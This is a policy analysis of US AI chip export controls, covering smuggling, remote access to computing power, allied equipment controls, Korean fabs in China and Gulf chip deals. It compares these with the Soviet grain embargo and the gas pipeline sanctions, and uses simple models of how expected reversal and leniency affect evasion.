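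The Justice Department announced the pleas in the Hao Global case, which involved H200s, on 8 December 2025, the same day that Trump cleared the chip for approved Chinese customers. Defendants could then argue that the government no longer thought the H200 too dangerous for China. But published accounts of the main cases do not report any defendant or judge relying on the H20 or H200 approvals, and no known ruling depends on them. The argument would be a weak defence, because the government still required a licence and had changed only which ones it would grant. It could matter more at sentencing, when a judge considers how much harm the offence did. It would not help in cases involving Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington has never approved for China and which made up much of the 2025 trade.

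### Renting instead of smuggling

A Chinese developer can rent computing power without owning any chips. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud service was not subject to the export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, explains that American controls therefore did not stop a foreign data centre from serving customers who could not lawfully have received the chips.

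Chinese companies used this opening. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives of data, to build AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centres and take the models back to China. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report. Epoch's smuggling estimate excludes rented chips, so the figures above understate how much controlled computing power Chinese companies could use.

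Renting computing power abroad probably reduced smuggling, because it was legal, needed no broker, and left the provider to keep the machines running. But a tenant could lose access overnight if Washington changed the rules. A Chinese company that expected tighter rules therefore had some reason to prefer a smuggled server, which would keep working once it was in China.

BIS asked about remote users before it controlled them. Its January 2026 policy on H200 licences, as published in the Federal Register, required applicants to list remote users who were located in China or seven other places, or had parent companies there, and to show that the buyer would screen out unauthorised users. This applied only to exporters seeking those licences, which a data centre in Malaysia with no Chinese owner didn't need.

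### Megaspeed and the resignation at Nvidia

Epoch cites reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth $4.6 billion or more, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia could account for about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 might have gone to China, or been in storage or somewhere nobody had checked. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that the company's web of owners may have ties to China.

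Singapore began investigating well before the US government acted in public. According to the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), police and customs opened an inquiry into several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025. They were looking for false declarations over server purchases, because Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. The US government therefore could not count on Singapore, its closest partner in the case, to punish breaches of US export controls, which were its main concern.

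On 12 November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese agent. AP could not confirm the reports (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*, 2026). Megaspeed said it took export-control compliance "extremely seriously", and China called the spying claims groundless. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that the former executive helped broker $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed.

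The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related firms on the Entity List on 23 November (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026). Singapore's prime minister said the next day that the country's own inquiry would continue (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026).

American officials say Megaspeed may have helped to move chips to China, which would have been illegal throughout. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports the suspicion that it also sold Chinese companies remote access, but the 2009 and 2014 opinions appeared to allow that. Anyone considering evasion might also notice that Washington blacklisted the company at least seven months after press reports of the missing chips, and eleven days after a scandal had removed the head of its main supplier.

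### The remote-access control of November 2026

On the day Huang resigned, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the BIS rule was nearly finished and might help the department answer its critics. The rule took effect on 19 November, alongside the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule and the new licence requirement for five countries. BIS issued the remote-access rule under ECRA without waiting for Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to write such a power into statute.

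The end-use control requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre, anywhere, that gives a significant amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, at one site or across sites linked to work as a unit. About 760 H100s would reach that threshold. Running at full theoretical speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they would need more than four years to perform the 10^26 operations that once triggered a report under Biden's executive order. The threshold therefore covers clusters far smaller than those used for frontier training, which makes sense if BIS also wants to limit the running of finished models.

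The control still applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre later takes on a large Chinese customer, whoever makes the change needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. BIS will decide applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

Existing providers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The truce with China expires on 10 January, five weeks before that deadline, so a provider could wait to see whether the control survives the next round of talks. Most would be unwise to do so, because a data centre needs new chips every few years and future restrictions would hurt the provider much more than applying for a licence. The main risk of applying is that BIS refuses and the provider loses its Chinese customer.

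Morrison Foerster describes BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments as significant but "contestable". A provider would contest them because, by Wiley's account, BIS had said for seventeen years that selling computing capacity was not an export. BIS could answer that this advice never covered shipping chips for a Chinese-owned company, since those shipments have needed a licence since 2023. Many providers, though, were neither Chinese-owned nor buying for a Chinese company. They relied on the absence of a control, which proved as easy to reverse as a control would have been.

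### Two effects on evasion

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that evasion earns a broker 10, and that the expected fine is 15 if the authorities punish every breach they detect. Now add the chance p that the government withdraws the control before the broker has sold the chips. Buyers can then order legally, and the gain falls from 10 to 4. Let f be the share of withdrawals after which officials also forgive past breaches. Evasion pays if

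10 − 6p > 15(1 − fp).

Raising p makes evasion more attractive only if f is above 40%. Even a broker who is sure the control will be withdrawn should stay out unless f is above 73%. If officials always forgive, p must exceed 56% for evasion to be worthwhile, compared with 33% when the example ignored the fall in price. The figures are invented, but they show why expecting a control to be withdrawn is different from expecting to be forgiven for breaking it. Someone may expect the H200 to become legal next year and still expect to go to prison for shipping it this year.

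The two effects also differ in how long they last. The fall in price hurts only brokers who still hold stock when legal supply arrives, so those who deliver within days face little risk from it. The hope of leniency lasts as long as the government can bring charges. Quick, well-connected smugglers will therefore probably respond mostly to the hope of leniency. Chinese buyers who expect legal supply will delay their purchases, which will lower today's price for everyone.

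### Prosecuting breaches of a withdrawn rule

Smugglers have little legal reason to expect a high f. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the price office had revoked a wartime ceiling on wholesale beef prices before sellers were charged with breaking it. A lower court dismissed the charges, but the Supreme Court reinstated them because the statute that made the breach a crime was still in force. The Court had ruled similarly on exports in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), holding that lifting an arms embargo did not end the liability of a company accused of breaking it.

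ECRA is still in force, so under *Hark* the government should still be able to prosecute violations that occurred before BIS withdrew an export rule, within the usual five-year limit. In 2024 Congress doubled the limit for sanctions violations to ten years but left the limit for export control violations at five. Some of the shipments alleged in Los Angeles date from October 2022 and would be too old to charge on their own after October 2027, though the limit for a conspiracy charge normally runs from the last act in the scheme.

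A smuggler's best hope is therefore leniency from officials, who can decline to prosecute, accept a small settlement or recommend a pardon. BIS has already shown some leniency to people further along the chain in its May 2026 guidance for existing data centres, but only to "bona fide operators", a term that, as Baker McKenzie points out, BIS did not define. The guidance also mentioned voluntary disclosure, which Greenberg Traurig read as a possible sign of tougher enforcement.

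### What tax amnesties show about expected leniency

Nobody has measured how expected leniency affects chip smuggling, but economists have studied tax amnesties, which let tax evaders come forward on easy terms. US states have held more than a hundred since the early 1980s, and many have held several, so people in those states can reasonably expect another.

James Alm, Michael McKee and William Beck tested the effect of tax amnesties in a laboratory experiment, *Amazing Grace* (1990). Participants earned money, chose how much of it to declare, and faced random audits and fines. Compliance fell after an amnesty, but stricter enforcement afterwards could offset the fall. In *The Revenue Impact of Repeated Tax Amnesties*, Luitel and Sobel (2007) found that American states' repeat amnesties raised less money at the time than their first ones and led to larger losses later. By contrast, Alm and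 Beck (1993) found in *Tax Amnesties and Compliance in the Long Run* that Colorado's 1985 amnesty had no lasting effect on collections, which is what one would expect if taxpayers believed it would not happen again.

The federal schemes for disclosing undeclared foreign accounts are a closer parallel to chip controls because they dealt with money hidden abroad. The Internal Revenue Service began them in 2009, and by the end of 2012 they had produced more than 39,000 disclosures and over $5.5 billion. The main penalty rose from 20% of the highest account balance in 2009 to 25% in 2011 and 27.5% in 2012, so people who waited for better terms faced a higher penalty. Even so, Langenmayr (2017), in *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes*, concluded from data on foreign bank deposits that the 2009 scheme had increased evasion, although such schemes can still raise revenue overall.

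These findings support the leniency half of the argument but don't test the other half, because an amnesty does not make tax evasion less profitable. The comparison is also loose in other ways. Laboratory experiments involve small stakes and no risk of prison. States tend to offer amnesties when they are short of money, so it is hard to separate the amnesty's effect from the recession's. And unlike a tax evader, who can pay what is owed, a smuggler can't bring the chips back.

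### Why the chip data cannot settle it

Events in the spring and summer of 2025 seem to test both effects. After Washington restricted the H20 in April, dealers sold about $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips in China within three months, the Financial Times found, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. When Washington reopened H20 sales in July, demand for grey-market chips seemed to drop, which fits the idea that legal supply undercuts smugglers. Epoch is unsure whether demand recovered once Beijing blocked the H20.

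But in May, in the middle of those three months, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, so hope of leniency could have encouraged smuggling along with the shortage. Nvidia's B200, the chip dealers wanted most, was also becoming available in quantity, so smuggling would probably have grown even without a change of policy.

The year after the May announcement has a similar problem. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that a supply-chain source told Reuters that Chinese firms' overseas units had bought hundreds of thousands of chips during that time. If so, uncertainty about the rule mattered a great deal. But the figure comes from one unnamed person, and some of the buyers may have honestly thought they needed no licence, rather than betting on leniency. Nvidia told Reuters that confusion about the rule did not affect it, since Commerce had sent it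 the requirement by letter.

Epoch's estimates can't show how the H20 ban affected smuggling either. Epoch spread its 2025 total over the year using the dates of the ban, because it had not observed smuggling quarter by quarter, so measuring the ban's effect from the result would only recover Epoch's assumption. The estimates also stop at the end of 2025, before the first H200 licence. Indictments are a worse measure of timing, because they come months or years after the offence and increase when prosecutors take more interest.

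Prices would be more useful. If dealers' prices in China fell in the days after Washington announced an approval, that would indicate that buyers expected legal supply. If smuggling grew while prices held steady, leniency would be a better explanation. Reporters have collected too few prices to test this. The clearest example is the tripling of H200 server prices in the year to October 2026. It came after Washington had approved the chip, so US approval had not eliminated the premium on smuggled chips while Beijing was still limiting imports.

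## Equipment controls, Korean factories and Gulf chip deals

If Chinese companies could make chips as good as Nvidia's at home, they would not need to smuggle Nvidia's chips or rent them abroad. Chinese manufacturers are held back mainly by a lack of equipment, and much of the best equipment comes from the Netherlands and Japan. Washington could restrict its own toolmakers in October 2022, but it needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict theirs, at a cost to companies that employ Dutch and Japanese voters. Those governments correspond to the ally in the earlier model, which joins a control only if it thinks an American reversal is unlikely enough.

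### Machines that China cannot yet replace

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, a step called lithography. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which prints the finest patterns, and it has been unable to sell them to China since 2019. The previous generation of machines uses deep ultraviolet light. The best of these, called immersion machines, pass the light through a thin layer of water. Factories can still make fairly advanced chips with them by printing a single layer in several passes, though this takes longer and spoils more chips. ASML makes most immersion machines, and Nikon, in Japan, makes the rest. Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, leads in machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals.

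No country of concern, including China, makes such tools at scale, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington policy group that wants tighter controls. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), which also supports tighter controls, says China has imported hundreds of Dutch immersion machines and that they need constant servicing by ASML. A sales ban does not affect machines already in Chinese factories, but a servicing ban would gradually disable them. This is why Washington and The Hague have argued about maintenance for years.

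### What the Netherlands and Japan adopted

American pressure on the Dutch began before the 2022 rules. According to the think tank CEPA, an American official told Dutch diplomats in 2019 that good allies did not sell such equipment to China, and that Washington could withhold American parts that ASML needed. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, later insisted that her government would not copy the American measures "one-to-one" (South China Morning Post, *Dutch minister says can't blindly follow US diktat*). By February 2023 the Dutch had reportedly agreed to a control of their own after talks with Washington (Fortune, 2023).

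Japan's control took effect in July 2023. Its trade ministry added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to the list of goods that need an export licence, under a general law on foreign exchange and trade, without naming China. The Dutch control, which also doesn't name China, followed in September as a ministerial regulation, and ASML could ship under licences it already held until the end of the year.

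The Dutch regulation depends on the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the current foreign trade minister, told parliament in a written answer that Dutch policy must therefore be neutral between countries and that officials must judge each licence application on its merits (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*). The Dutch and Japanese controls rest on each country's own security judgement, so an American reversal would not remove their legal basis. But a minister in either country can change them without a vote in parliament, which makes them not much harder to withdraw than a BIS rule.

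High sales to China made the business that ASML and Tokyo Electron lost to the controls look smaller than it was. China's share of ASML's machine sales by value rose from about 14% in 2022 to about 41% in 2024 because Chinese factories were stocking up on the models that were still legal. Tokyo Electron made more than 40% of its sales in China in the year to March 2024. In January 2024 ASML expected the new limits to reduce its sales to China that year by 10% to 15%, or between €0.6 billion and €1 billion based on its 2023 sales there. Tokyo Electron's loss is harder to separate from the effect of the same buying rush.

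In September 2024 the Dutch extended their licence requirement to two older immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, which the United States had restricted on its own a year earlier (South China Morning Post). Reinette Klever, the minister at the time, said the step was "for our security", and Techzine's *Dutch government 'harmonizes' ASML restrictions with US* stresses that it was not a ban. Matching the American rule also returned licensing decisions for these machines to The Hague, which was probably another motive. The American rule had forced ASML to ask Washington for permission to sell Dutch machines that contained American parts, and members of three Dutch parties had protested, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch politicians angered by U.S. move to block ASML exports to China*.

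### Since Washington reopened chip sales

In July 2025 Washington agreed to license Nvidia's H20 for China, and that December it cleared the far stronger H200. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan appears to have loosened a control since then. The Dutch have refused to stop ASML from servicing older machines, but they were already resisting this in April 2024, when the Biden administration pressed them to do it (Fortune (2024)). South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan have all joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates AI supply chains. The Dutch signed in June 2026, the same week that Sjoerdsma lobbied Congress against a bill on chip equipment.

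ASML has come closest to citing the reopenings. Hsiao reports in *ASML sees easing of export rules as ecosystem boost* that the company called the loosening a good sign for the industry in July 2025. In a written reply to a Dutch broadcaster, ASML (2025) said China could buy advanced chips from Nvidia as far as the American government allowed. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, went further in an interview republished by AIChief. He said that Nvidia keeps its lead by selling China products a few generations old, and that "the same approach should apply to our products".

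Fouquet's complaint is about fairness, and he wants the same latitude that Nvidia has. He did not argue that the Dutch government should hold back because Washington might change its mind.

The Dutch government has not made that argument in public either. Sjoerdsma did not mention the H20 or the H200 in his answers to parliament in May and June 2026. He objected to American law applying to Dutch companies and warned that broad measures could make trade and investment less predictable. The Japanese government has said even less.

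But officials' public silence about US reliability is weak evidence that they have no doubts. A minister who called Washington unreliable would offend an ally and gain nothing, while an objection about jurisdiction is polite and legally sound. Dutch officials also had recent reason to doubt Washington privately, because it had suspended the Affiliates Rule within weeks of the Dutch intervention at Nexperia.

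### The attempt to compel alignment

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that other countries must not undermine American controls by "backfilling", or selling what American firms may not. *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that he threatened unilateral action if they did not comply. Two months later BIS began licensing H20 sales to China.

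Members of Congress from both parties took up the threat in April 2026 with the MATCH Act. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) explains that the bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. If they did not, BIS would have to extend American jurisdiction to all their chipmaking tools built with American technology, which in practice means nearly every advanced tool. Officials would presume against granting licences, including licences to service machines that customers already own.

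The bill would also bind Washington. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that no later administration could undo these controls by itself. This should appeal to an ally that mainly fears an American reversal, because p in the model would be lower, and estimating it would mean guessing about the next Congress instead of the next president.

The Dutch government has fought the bill anyway. Sjoerdsma warned in Washington against "cooperation by force" (Sterling and Alper, *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*). In November the government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*), and eight days later Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). If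 Congress passes the bill, the government plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and ask Washington not to enforce it, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), which cites Reuters. That request can succeed only if the president is willing to leave a statute unenforced, so changeable US policy can sometimes help the Dutch.

The sales at stake are large enough to explain much of this. The Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad estimated that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML is also growing quickly outside China. China's share of its sales is expected to fall from 33% in 2025 to about 20% in 2026, yet the company reported record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter. At 20%, China would still account for over €2 billion of sales in a quarter that size.

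Chinese customers seem to have responded to the bill before any vote. In April an analyst at the bank Jefferies suggested that ASML's unexpectedly strong sales of immersion machines might partly reflect early purchases prompted by the bill (RTÉ). Chinese companies had similarly brought forward purchases of the H20 chip a year earlier. If the analyst is right, a long public debate about a sales control gives its targets time to prepare. A ban on servicing is harder to get around, although factories can stockpile some spare parts.

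In July lawmakers moved the bill into the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on China (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Its passage is uncertain. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the bill too broad and likely to slip to the next year unless Congress could amend it in time. Sjoerdsma was again travelling to Washington. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* calls aligning allied controls by American law "politically ambitious and operationally ambiguous". A government that might have agreed to a control can refuse to let another country impose it, as in the 1982 dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline.

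### Korean and Taiwanese factories in China

South Korea is exposed to US controls mainly through its companies' factories in China. Samsung makes memory chips in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes them in Wuxi and Dalian. Taiwan's TSMC makes older kinds of processor in Nanjing. All these factories use American equipment, so the October 2022 rules could have stopped the companies from replacing worn parts.

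BIS first gave the companies one-year permissions. In October 2023 it gave Samsung and SK Hynix standing permissions instead by making their plants "validated end users", a status that lets approved foreign sites receive specified goods without separate licences. TSMC's Nanjing plant got the same status in 2024. In late August and early September 2025 BIS revoked the status for all three companies, effective at the end of the year. It said it intended to license what the existing plants needed to keep running, but not expansion or technology upgrades. Around the new year it issued annual licences for 2026.

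Unlike a standing permission, which continues until officials withdraw it, an annual licence lapses unless they renew it, so a dispute between departments or a month of bad publicity can be enough to end it. When officials withdrew standing permission in 2025, they gave 120 days' notice.

One-year licences push a company towards quick improvements to what it already has and away from new production lines. As a rough example, suppose new equipment costs 100 and earns 25 a year for eight years, but the earnings stop if the company loses its licence. If renewal is certain, the equipment earns 200. With a 90% chance of renewal each year, it earns about 142 on average, and with an 80% chance it earns 104, barely more than its cost before interest. A smaller improvement that also costs 100 but earns 60 a year for only two years can earn at most 120. However, it breaks even with a 67% chance of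 renewal, while the eight-year project needs about 79%.

The Korean companies' actions fit this only in part. In October 2026 Reuters reported that both were upgrading their Chinese plants to make more advanced memory chips, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). Analysts attributed the upgrades to competition and demand from AI. The companies went ahead even though their executives complained openly about the political strain and the yearly licences limited what they could install. Samsung said it was working closely with Washington, which suggests that BIS has not applied its 2025 line against better technology very strictly. The plants and staff were already in place, so an upgrade may have paid for itself quickly in a year of high memory prices.

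SK Hynix's expansion plan went worse. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to spend $45 billion on two flash-memory plants in Marcy, New York, but only if Washington let SK Hynix ship American equipment to enlarge its Dalian factory. The company argued that the extra production in China would help to pay for the American plants (AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026)). Officials held up the licences. The project also faced a deadline, because an American tax credit was due to expire at the end of the year (Wang (2026), *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan*). The credit is worth 35% of qualifying investment, so the project could have received as much as $16 billion. On 4 December Reuters reported that Solidigm had dropped the plan.

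The governor's office blamed the Trump administration for failing to "clear a path". The county's chief official cited both the missing licences and the expiring credit (China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026)). A source told Reuters that the weakening market for flash memory had also contributed. Prices fell across all product lines in November, and the research firm TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). Few companies would start a $45 billion plant on that forecast, even with every licence.

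The licence delay was not a reversal either, because BIS had announced in 2025 that it would not license expansion in China, and Dalian was an expansion. SK Hynix was betting that a large American factory would get it an exception. That was a reasonable bet. The government had let H20 sales resume during a trade truce and allowed H200 sales in return for a share of the revenue, and exceptions like these encourage companies to plan on getting their own.

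Korean chipmakers also face a tighter rule. In November 2026, BIS sharply narrowed a fast track that let foundries use approved packaging companies to clear orders from chip designers in third countries. The change was meant to stop Chinese buyers from ordering through shell companies, but the Korean newspaper Electronic Times (2026) reports fears that it could harm Samsung's foundry business and Korean packagers.

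### Chips for the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want American chips, and Washington wants their money and wants them to keep their distance from China. Exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to either country since 2023, partly because officials feared that the chips would end up in China. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) recounts that the Biden administration took months to help broker a deal between Microsoft and the Emirati AI company G42, and never reached a broader agreement with the UAE. The Diffusion Rule then put both countries in its middle tier, with a cap on chip imports.

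President Trump announced agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia during a visit in May 2025, days after BIS had dropped that rule. The UAE planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. It promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as the ones it built at home, and to tighten its safeguards against diversion. Saudi Arabia pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States, and later raised this to almost $1 trillion. The higher figure is close to the kingdom's annual economic output, so it is better treated as an aspiration.

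These agreements give the buyers no legal right to chips, because they still need BIS licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. The press had reported that the May plan involved 500,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE, a fifth of them for G42, so the first licence covered about a third of G42's share for one year.

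A licence sets the maximum number of chips a company may ship but does not show how many have arrived. Microsoft gave one of the few counts of installed chips in November 2025. It had installed the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE under Biden-era licences, and it had new permission to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more.

Four Democratic senators, led by Elizabeth Warren, challenged the Emirati deal in February 2026 with S. Res. 598, which condemned the sales and called on Trump to reverse them. In her speech, printed in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin Push for Vote on Senate Floor* (2026), Warren cited American security officials who thought G42 could pass technology to China. She also cited new reporting that representatives of a senior Abu Dhabi royal had agreed, four days before the inauguration, to buy 49% of the Trump family's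 crypto company for $500 million. Trump denied knowing about the purchase. G42 has said it removed Chinese hardware from its systems and sold its Chinese investments.

A resolution of one chamber has no legal force, so even a successful vote would have left the licences in place. The allegations could matter more later, because a future president whose allies already describe a deal as corrupt would have a ready reason to stop renewing the licences, however the chips in Abu Dhabi are being used. A Gulf government that secured quick approval through personal ties to one administration may have increased the risk that the next one will reverse it.

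The two sides limit their exposure by moving in stages. BIS licenses chips in batches and the investors release money over years, so either can stop if the other does. This resembles the mutual restraint in de Figueiredo's model, and it may hold the deals together better than a signed promise would. The Gulf states have less protection once the data centers are built, because only Washington can license the best replacement chips.

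Before the deals were signed, the Carnegie Endowment warned that separate bargains with many countries would need more negotiators and licensing staff than the State and Commerce Departments had. The shortage could lead officials to trade valuable technology for minor concessions or hold up exports by accident.

### Fear of reversal or ordinary interest

The Dutch record fits better with allied governments following their own commercial and security interests than with their fearing an American reversal. Fear of a reversal should have changed their behaviour after July 2025, whereas governments following their own interests should have raised much the same objections before and after. Dutch governments resisted American pressure before 2023, tightened their rules in 2024 when they saw a security reason and a chance to recover control of the licensing, and refused to restrict servicing under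 both Biden and Trump. Their opposition to a bill that would make American controls more durable points the same way, although they might accept more durable controls without the bill's compulsion.

The Carnegie Endowment warned in May 2025 that the Netherlands and Japan could slow their cooperation or even loosen existing controls if Washington cut close allies off from American chips. Washington did not do so, and neither country loosened its controls.

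The earlier model helps to explain why the reopenings did so little. In that model, matching a control costs the ally 10 and brings a benefit of 15, all of which is lost if Washington withdraws, so the ally stays out once the chance of reversal, p, exceeds one third. Suppose instead that 6 of the 15 is a gain to the ally's own security that does not depend on Washington, such as keeping its best machines out of foreign weapons programmes or keeping its technical lead. The ally then joins if 6 + 9(1 − p) is more than 10, and the threshold rises to 56%. A control that an ally has justified to its own parliament on its own grounds can therefore survive a good deal of American inconsistency. But the ally will be slow to extend the control for Washington's sake, since the next step usually brings less security and costs more in sales.

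The reopenings were also a mild test of Dutch and Japanese controls, because Washington let Nvidia sell older chips to China but kept the restrictions on American chipmaking equipment that the Netherlands and Japan had matched. The test would be harder if a trade deal let American toolmakers sell Chinese factories the kinds of machine that Dutch and Japanese rules still restrict. Tokyo Electron and ASM, a smaller Dutch toolmaker, would then lose orders to American rivals, and their governments would have to say whether their own security reasons still held.

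## The Soviet grain embargo and gas pipeline sanctions

Allied governments have had little more than a year to react to the reopening of chip sales, which is too short a time to show lasting effects. Two American controls on trade with the Soviet Union offer a longer record. President Carter restricted grain sales in January 1980, and President Reagan ended the restriction in April 1981. Reagan restricted exports of equipment for a Siberian gas pipeline in December 1981, extended the restrictions to European companies the following June, and lifted them in November 1982.

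### Seventeen million tons of grain

Carter announced the grain embargo on 4 January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. After a very poor harvest, the Soviet Union planned to import about 36 million tons of grain in the year to September 1980, mostly from the United States, to feed its livestock. Carter blocked 17 million tons but let through the 8 million that Washington had promised in a five-year agreement.

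The embargo depended on other exporters limiting their sales, which Argentina refused to do. Canada, Australia and the European Community promised not to replace the American grain. But according to the CIA's *USSR* (1981), a secret assessment from that February, they would accept no limit firmer than "traditional or historic levels", which turned out to mean at least as much as they had sold in any earlier year. The table gives the CIA's figures in millions of tons, for years running from October to September.

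| Supplier | 1978–79 | 1979–80, expected before the embargo | 1979–80, estimated | 1980–81, forecast with the embargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15.3 | 25.9 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| Argentina | 1.6 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Canada | 1.9 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Australia | 0.6 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| All suppliers | 20.3 | 36.0 | 27.6 | 34.1 |
| US share | 75% | 72% | 30% | 23% |

The Soviet Union thus replaced about half of the lost grain in the first year. The Christian Science Monitor's *The grain embargo did pinch the Russians* put the amount replaced much higher, at about 15 million tons, because it included grain that Moscow stopped sending to its Eastern European allies, which could still buy in the West. The CIA thought Moscow had diverted less than a million tons this way. Soviet meat production fell by 3% in 1980, but the bad harvest would have held it back anyway, and Moscow kept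 the fall in animal feed to about 2% by drawing on its stocks.

By early 1981 the embargo was weakening. Reagan had campaigned against it, and the CIA reported that Australia and the European Community, the only large exporters still limiting their sales, both planned to review their policy after he took office on 20 January. The timing suggests that, like the ally in the earlier model, they were waiting to see whether Washington would keep its own embargo. Australia and Canada also complained that the United States had broken a promise not to take their traditional customers when it signed a grain agreement with China.

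### How much of the market came back

The CIA expected the Soviet Union to return to American corn and soybeans if the embargo ended, and probably to cancel or defer similar orders elsewhere. It expected this because moving the same amount of grain through Argentina's shallow ports took roughly twice as many ships, and Soviet ports were already congested.

But in 1980 the Soviet Union had agreed to buy 22.5 million tons of Argentine corn, sorghum and soybeans over several years. In October 1981, the Christian Science Monitor's *Grain deal helps Soviets edge out US as Argentina's top trade partner* reported that Argentine wheat exports to the Soviet Union had also risen by 2,000%, to nearly 2.5 million tons. Reagan's decision to lift the embargo six months earlier had not undone either change.

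In *Effects on the USSR of the 1980 U.S. Embargo on Agricultural Exports*, a 1987 study for the US Department of Agriculture, Zeimetz found that the American share of the Soviet market fell immediately and substantially. Zeimetz wrote that the Soviet Union had reasons besides the embargo to rethink its dependence on imported grain, since it was short of hard currency and its energy exports bought less food than before.

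Economists have disagreed about whether the embargo, besides losing the United States part of the Soviet market, damaged its reputation as a supplier everywhere. U.S. Wheat Associates' *Effects of 1980 Grain Embargo Echo Through the Years* gives the wheat industry's view that the harm lasted for decades. The Department of Agriculture's main study, published in November 1986, instead attributed most of the lost American share of world trade to global recession, a strong dollar and high real interest rates. American farm exports reached a record in 1981, after the embargo had begun, and fell only later, which supports the department's explanation.

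*Domestic Policy Response Caused Long Term Damage*, Bookins's 1987 reply to that study, accepted its individual findings but argued that it had separated causes that belonged together. To protect farmers from the embargo, the government raised the wheat loan rate, which works as a price floor, from $2.35 a bushel to $3.20 during 1980. Congress then started from the higher figure when it wrote the 1981 farm law, which set a minimum of $3.55 for the 1982 crop. The floor held up world prices and encouraged foreign farmers to plant more just as demand weakened. Reagan could end the embargo quickly, but if Bookins is right, the compensation for it became part of a statute and continued to reduce American farmers' sales.

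farmdoc daily, a University of Illinois publication on farm economics, adds that the 1980 embargo was the fourth American restriction on crop exports in seven years. Washington had banned soybean exports in the summer of 1973 to hold down domestic prices, and had halted grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1974 and 1975. The 2018 analysis suggests that the four did more damage together than each would have done alone. That is plausible, because a buyer can dismiss one interruption as exceptional more easily than four, but it also means that nobody can isolate what the 1980 embargo did to the American reputation.

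### The pipeline sanctions

Poland's communist government declared martial law on 13 December 1981 and began arresting the leaders of Solidarity, an independent trade union. Reagan held Moscow partly responsible. On 29 December, after giving European governments about five hours' notice, the administration suspended licences for high-technology exports to the Soviet Union, including oil and gas equipment. *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (Nephew, 2019) reports that some officials had wanted to stop the Siberian pipeline well before the events in Poland. The pipeline would roughly double Western Europe's imports of Soviet gas by 1988, and these officials feared that Moscow could then threaten to cut off supplies.

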